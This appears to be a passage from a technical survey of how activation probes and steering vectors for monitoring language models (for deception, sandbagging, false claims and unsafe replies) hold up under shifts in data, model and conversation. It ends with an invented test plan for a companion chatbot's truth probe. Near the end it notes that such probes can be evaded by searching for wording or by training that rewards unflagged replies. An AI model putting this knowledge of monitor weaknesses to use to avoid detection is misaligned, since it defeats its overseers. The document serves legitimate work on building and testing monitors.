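In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) choose dimensions from the training data. They use a language model to judge whether the examples at the two ends of each principal component differ in something like deception. Probes on the chosen components closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test data for insider trading, but only 25% for *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance).

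A similar approach can protect steering vectors from an unbalanced dataset. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. One standard type of vector lost 46% of its steering score and pointed almost entirely along the topic. A projection that filtered out variation unrelated to the concept kept 88% of the score it had on balanced data, without using topic labels. The experiment was a toy one with ten concepts, but it shows that even a large dataset can produce a poor direction if one topic dominates it.

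### Measuring angles to fixed examples

*Anchored representations* replace the model's own coordinates altogether. The researcher picks a few hundred examples, the *anchors*, and records the model's state on each. The method then describes any new state $x$ by its angle to every anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{x^\top a_i}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert a_i \rVert}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, each state becomes a list of 300 angles, which are the input to an ordinary linear probe. In the main version, $x$ is the states from all layers joined into one vector.

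*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* developed this method mainly to move probes between models, but also tested changes of data within one model. These are AUROCs averaged over several models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Standard probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Science questions (SciQ) | 0.749 | 0.880 |
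| Competition maths (MATH) | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.630 | 0.753 |
| Unsafe replies, curated prompts (BeaverTails) | Unsafe replies, real chats (Toxic-chat) | 0.727 | 0.702 |
| Unsafe replies, real chats (Toxic-chat) | Unsafe replies, curated prompts (BeaverTails) | 0.839 | 0.855 |

The anchored probe gained a lot on questions and maths, but across the two safety tests it did no better on average. In the safety test where it did worse, the new texts were further from the anchors, which suggests that anchors should resemble the data the monitor will be used on. An anchored version that read only one layer still reached 0.853 in the first row, so using all the layers wasn't the main source of that gain.

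A better ranking also doesn't guarantee that a probe will be useful as an alarm. On the word problems, with a threshold that wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect solutions, the anchored probe recognised only 36.6% of the correct ones, though this was twice the standard probe's 18.3%.

Fine-tuning also degraded anchored probes less than standard ones. After Qwen 2.5 7B was fine-tuned on examples of refusals, the AUROC for detecting unsafe prompts fell by 0.048 to 0.081 with standard probes and by at most 0.012 with anchored ones. In the 3B model, the drops were 0.080 to 0.098 and 0.033 to 0.042. A shorter question format lowered performance by an average of 0.111 for standard probes and 0.081 for anchored ones.

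Transferring a probe to another model worked less predictably. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a transferred probe for correct maths solutions scored 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on that model scored 0.787, so the model's activations did contain information about correctness that the transferred probe did not detect.

The paper didn't test assigned personas, and it leaves long inputs and conversations with many turns to future work. Another limitation is that a probe on angles no longer corresponds to a single direction that a developer can add to the model's state.

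### What each repair is good for

| Repair | What it can fix | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Scores that shift while the ranking holds | Labelled examples of both classes | Lost or reversed rankings |
| More varied training data | Probes that follow a cue specific to one dataset | Labels for each kind of case | Kinds of case missing from training |
| Specialised probes | Known problems that a general probe ranks badly | A list of threats, and more false alarms | Threats not on the list |
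| Persona components | Weak transfer between datasets | Role-play replies from the model | Some pairs that already transferred well |
| Anchored representations | Some changes of task, format or weights | Several hundred anchors and states from many layers | Some safety data and some new models |
| Activation capping | Drift from the default assistant | Changes to the model's replies | Languages with a different baseline |

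For long inputs, the rule for combining token scores needs a separate fix, whichever probe produces the scores. None of these studies applied persona components or anchors to the hardest known case, in which a factuality direction reverses during a conversation.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot with a name, a life story and a warm manner. The company wants to be alerted when the chatbot tells a user something false, such as that antibiotics cure colds. It has a truth probe that works on neutral prompts, and it is also considering steering the chatbot towards true answers. The case and its results are invented.

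The company first defines a false claim as one that contradicts established facts about the real world, whatever the companion believes. It leaves out claims that belong to the story, such as the companion saying she grew up by the sea, even though they are false of the model. The concept is speaker-independent, so a reading that follows the companion's beliefs counts as a failure.

Next it lists the contexts the probe will run in, including the companion's system prompt, users who want agreement, conversations of a hundred messages, and a version of the model fine-tuned on companion dialogue. For the long conversations, it writes one set of questions about the conversation's subject and another about unrelated subjects. A factuality direction can reverse on one set and hold on the other, and a single average would hide this.

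The company then inserts a true answer and a false one after each conversation. Both are in the companion's voice and matched for length and tone, so the probe can't tell them apart by recognising the companion. In the agreement test, the user always hopes for the false answer, so a probe that detects agreement instead of truth will do badly. The company also labels a sample of the companion's own replies, in case inserted text produces unusual internal states.

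Before scoring anything, the company freezes the probe's weights, layer, token position, input scaling, rule for combining tokens, and threshold. Here the threshold flags 5% of true claims on neutral prompts. If the company later changes any of these choices because of the results, it needs new test data.

The company uses 200 true and 200 false answers in each context. For $n$ examples per class and an AUROC of $A$, a standard approximation gives the standard error as

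$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{A(1-A) + (n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} + \frac{2A^2}{1+A} - 2A^2\right)}.$$

With $n = 200$ and $A = 0.90$, the standard error is about 0.016, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.87 to 0.93. With 50 examples per class, the standard error would be twice as large.

The formula assumes independent examples, and 200 questions added to one conversation are not independent. The company therefore writes 20 conversations for each context and asks ten questions in each. It estimates the error by repeatedly resampling whole conversations, which usually gives a wider interval than the formula does.

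Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes more data than measuring the ranking. If the probe flags none of 200 true claims, its real false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The company would need about 3,000 true claims without a false alarm to lower that limit to 0.1%.

It then reports the ranking and the threshold separately. It also fits a new probe in each context to see whether the information is still there, and it tests steering. It sets the steering strength by the size of the side effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and keeps it fixed across contexts:

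| Context | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, refit | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Effect of steering on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 | 10% | 5% | +12 points |
| Companion prompt | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2% | 26% | +11 points |
| User hopes for the false answer | 0.90 | 0.96 | 43% | 5% | +3 points |
| Long conversation, unrelated subjects | 0.96 | 0.97 | 20% | 5% | +10 points |
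| Long conversation, same subject | 0.30 | 0.94 | 81% | 44% | −6 points |
| Fine-tuned companion | 0.97 | 0.98 | 41% | 1% | +9 points |

Under the companion prompt, the probe ranks claims as well as before, within the margin of error, but it flags a quarter of true claims as false. After fine-tuning, it instead misses two in five false claims. The company can set a separate threshold for each case because it always knows which prompt and which version of the model it is running.

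When users hope for a false answer, the drop to 0.90 is too large to be chance. The refitted probe does better, so the model's states still contain the distinction. The company should add such examples to the training data, with labels that follow the facts. It should then test the new probe on a form of pressure left out of training, such as a user threatening to end the friendship.

In long conversations about the same subject, the ranking reverses, and a new threshold can't fix that. Reversing the score would make the probe wrong on unrelated subjects in the same conversation, and the company has no reliable way to tell which questions are affected. Activation capping might prevent the reversal by keeping the model near the default assistant, but it could also remove the character that users came for.

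So the company shouldn't use the probe's reading there. It could instead copy each factual claim into a neutral prompt, where the probe works, and score the claim again. This takes an extra pass through the model and doesn't suit claims that depend on the conversation, such as "that dose is safe for you". The company would have to test this method, as it would any other repair.

Steering has to pass its own test. It helps in five of the six contexts but does harm in long conversations, so the company should either switch it off there or not use it at all. Averaging the six rows would give +6.5 points and hide the harm.

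Even a probe that passed in every row could fail in a context nobody listed. The company can estimate this risk by keeping a few contexts out of development, but those will still be contexts someone thought of.

The probe might also be tracking something else that matches the facts on every test question, such as the assistant's default belief. It could then miss false claims that the assistant believes, which may matter most to a user asking about an unusual illness. Questions that the assistant gets wrong would help separate what is true from what it believes, but the company needs outside experts to label them.

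The plan doesn't cover deliberate evasion either. Someone could search for wording that gets past the probe, or later training could reward the model for replies that the probe doesn't flag. An accurate probe reading also doesn't show that the model uses the direction to produce its replies, and the steering test shows only what happens when a developer artificially changes the model's activations along that direction. The results apply to one set of weights, so the company has to repeat the plan after each update.
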